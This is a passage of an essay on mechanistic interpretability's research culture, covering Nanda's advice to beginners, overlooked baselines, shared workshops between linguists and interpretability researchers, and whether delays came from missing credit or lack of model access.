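The most direct defence of a short reading list is that people learn this kind of research by doing it. Nanda's earlier guide, *Concrete Steps to Get Started*, told beginners to spend at least a third of their time writing code and playing with models. The 2025 guide is stricter and tells them to learn the minimum in at most a month of full-time work, which Nanda puts at roughly 200 hours, and then start doing research. He has often seen academics spend months reading papers before writing any code, and tells beginners not to do this.

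After the first month, people spend two to four weeks on throwaway projects lasting one to five days each. Nanda tells them not to worry about novelty at this stage. He saves his warning against repeating existing work for later, when they take on longer projects. He calls this a common mistake and thinks there is much less excuse for it now that language models can search the literature.

This seems right for a beginner. Experiments on small models take minutes, so a beginner who rediscovers something in a three-day project loses little time and understands it better afterwards. One reader of the guide admitted that they had followed links from one article to the next and got much less done than they would have by trying something.

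The approach is weaker at catching mistakes that a beginner doesn't know exist. A beginner who asks a language model whether anyone has steered a model towards happiness will get a list of earlier papers, but one whose probe scores 97% has no obvious reason to check whether a probe on an untrained network scores 96%. Nanda tells beginners to assume their results are false and try to break them, and he expects them to know the standard baselines by the time they write a paper. A page of known mistakes, each with the experiment that revealed it, would take one of the 200 hours and cover much of what the reading lists leave out.

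### Signs of repair

The communities share more institutions than they did in 2023. At the first Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, held at ICML in 2024, Naomi Saphra and Atticus Geiger were on a panel with Stella Biderman of EleutherAI and Arthur Conmy of Google DeepMind. The workshop's announcement, *Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Happening at ICML 2024*, asked for negative results and software as well as papers, and welcomed work outside "traditional" mechanistic interpretability.

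In 2025 Amodei complained of "cultural resistance in academia" and worried about reports that ICML had rejected a very popular interpretability workshop for what looked like a pretext. His account was secondhand, and conferences reject many workshops. The workshop was held at NeurIPS that December and returned to ICML in July 2026.

The organisers have also kept the definition wide. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025) at NeurIPS invited any work that helps people use a network's internal states to understand it. This is close to the broad technical meaning of "mechanistic", and most of what linguists had published on probes would qualify. The following year's call for papers, *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (2026), allowed work at any stage, including papers already accepted to ICML's main programme, and presenting there didn't count as formal publication. A linguist could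 therefore present work at the workshop and still publish it elsewhere. Saphra and Wiegreffe, however, complained about movement in the other direction, from mechanistic interpretability to the ACL meetings, which an open workshop at ICML doesn't address.

Joint papers probably do more, because co-authors have to agree on a reference list. *Open Problems*, a survey written jointly by Sharkey and colleagues, went through open peer review and appeared in a journal in September 2025. Barez and colleagues trace today's methods to work done well before 2020. For example, they connect circuit discovery in language models with research from the 1990s that turned small recurrent networks into finite-state machines, which are diagrams of states and the transitions between them. They hope these links will help readers tell new methods from adaptations and notice when a debate has happened before.

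People also carry knowledge when they change jobs, and Strauss and colleagues observe that academics constantly move to company labs and back. Open models and tools help too. Korznikov's team worked on models from Google and Meta, using a free software library for training autoencoders. Money from the labs is harder to trace. Amodei mentions investments in interpretability start-ups, but the funder Nanda recommends to newcomers is a charity, Open Philanthropy.

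### Lost credit or lack of access

If a useful experiment came two years later than it could have, the delay might be due to missing references, but universities may also have lacked the model or the computing power. The two explanations predict different dates. If lack of access caused the delay, the experiment should follow soon after somebody releases an open model or tool. If missing credit caused it, the experiment should follow when somebody points out the older work, with no change in access.

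By this standard, the AxBench comparison of January 2025 fits the access explanation. It relied on Gemma Scope, which Google DeepMind had released only the year before and which would have been expensive to reproduce. The measured comparisons with random networks don't fit, because almost anyone in the field could have run a small version in 2023, when Cunningham's team could train an autoencoder in under an hour.

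Missing credit may not have been the cause. Linguists knew about the 2018 results on untrained networks, and if such knowledge were enough, one of them should have tested autoencoders this way in late 2023 or 2024. They may have been uninterested in the method or waiting to see whether it lasted. To make a persuasive case that missing credit was the cause, someone would have to compare several teams with similar skills and equipment and show that those that knew the older warnings avoided the mistake or caught it sooner.

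Co-authorship, which Roytburg and Miller used in place of citations, might roughly indicate which teams knew about earlier work. One could check whether mechanistic papers with a co-author from NLP ran the proper controls more often than those without one. But teams with such a co-author may also be more experienced in general. Roytburg and Miller's measure would also miss most newcomers, because it excludes everyone with only one paper, which left 22% of the authors in their data.

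A more convincing test would be an experiment in which a mentoring programme gives a random half of its participants a short account of the old pitfalls. Someone who doesn't know which participants received it would later check whether each project includes a suitable control. If 30% of projects would include one without the reading and 60% with it, the trial would need about 42 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold. The total of about 84 is more people than Nanda mentored in four years, but several programmes could run the trial together.

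Even a proven delay in interpretability research might not have delayed progress on safety. Barez and colleagues call the assumption that understanding a model makes it safer "largely untested", and ask whether people could do the same safety tasks as well without looking inside the model. A delay would have affected safety only if it held back a safeguard that companies use.

Probes come closest to being a case where a credit gap slowed safety research, since Google now uses them to detect misuse of Gemini. Its interpretability team first put great effort into autoencoders, and Nanda told 80,000 Hours only in the summer of 2025 that he had become "a big convert to probes". If the team had started with probes, Google might have had those monitors earlier. But Nanda had known about probing since at least 2022 and preferred to work on other methods. Citing the linguists would have made no difference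 unless it had also persuaded him that their simpler method was better for the job.
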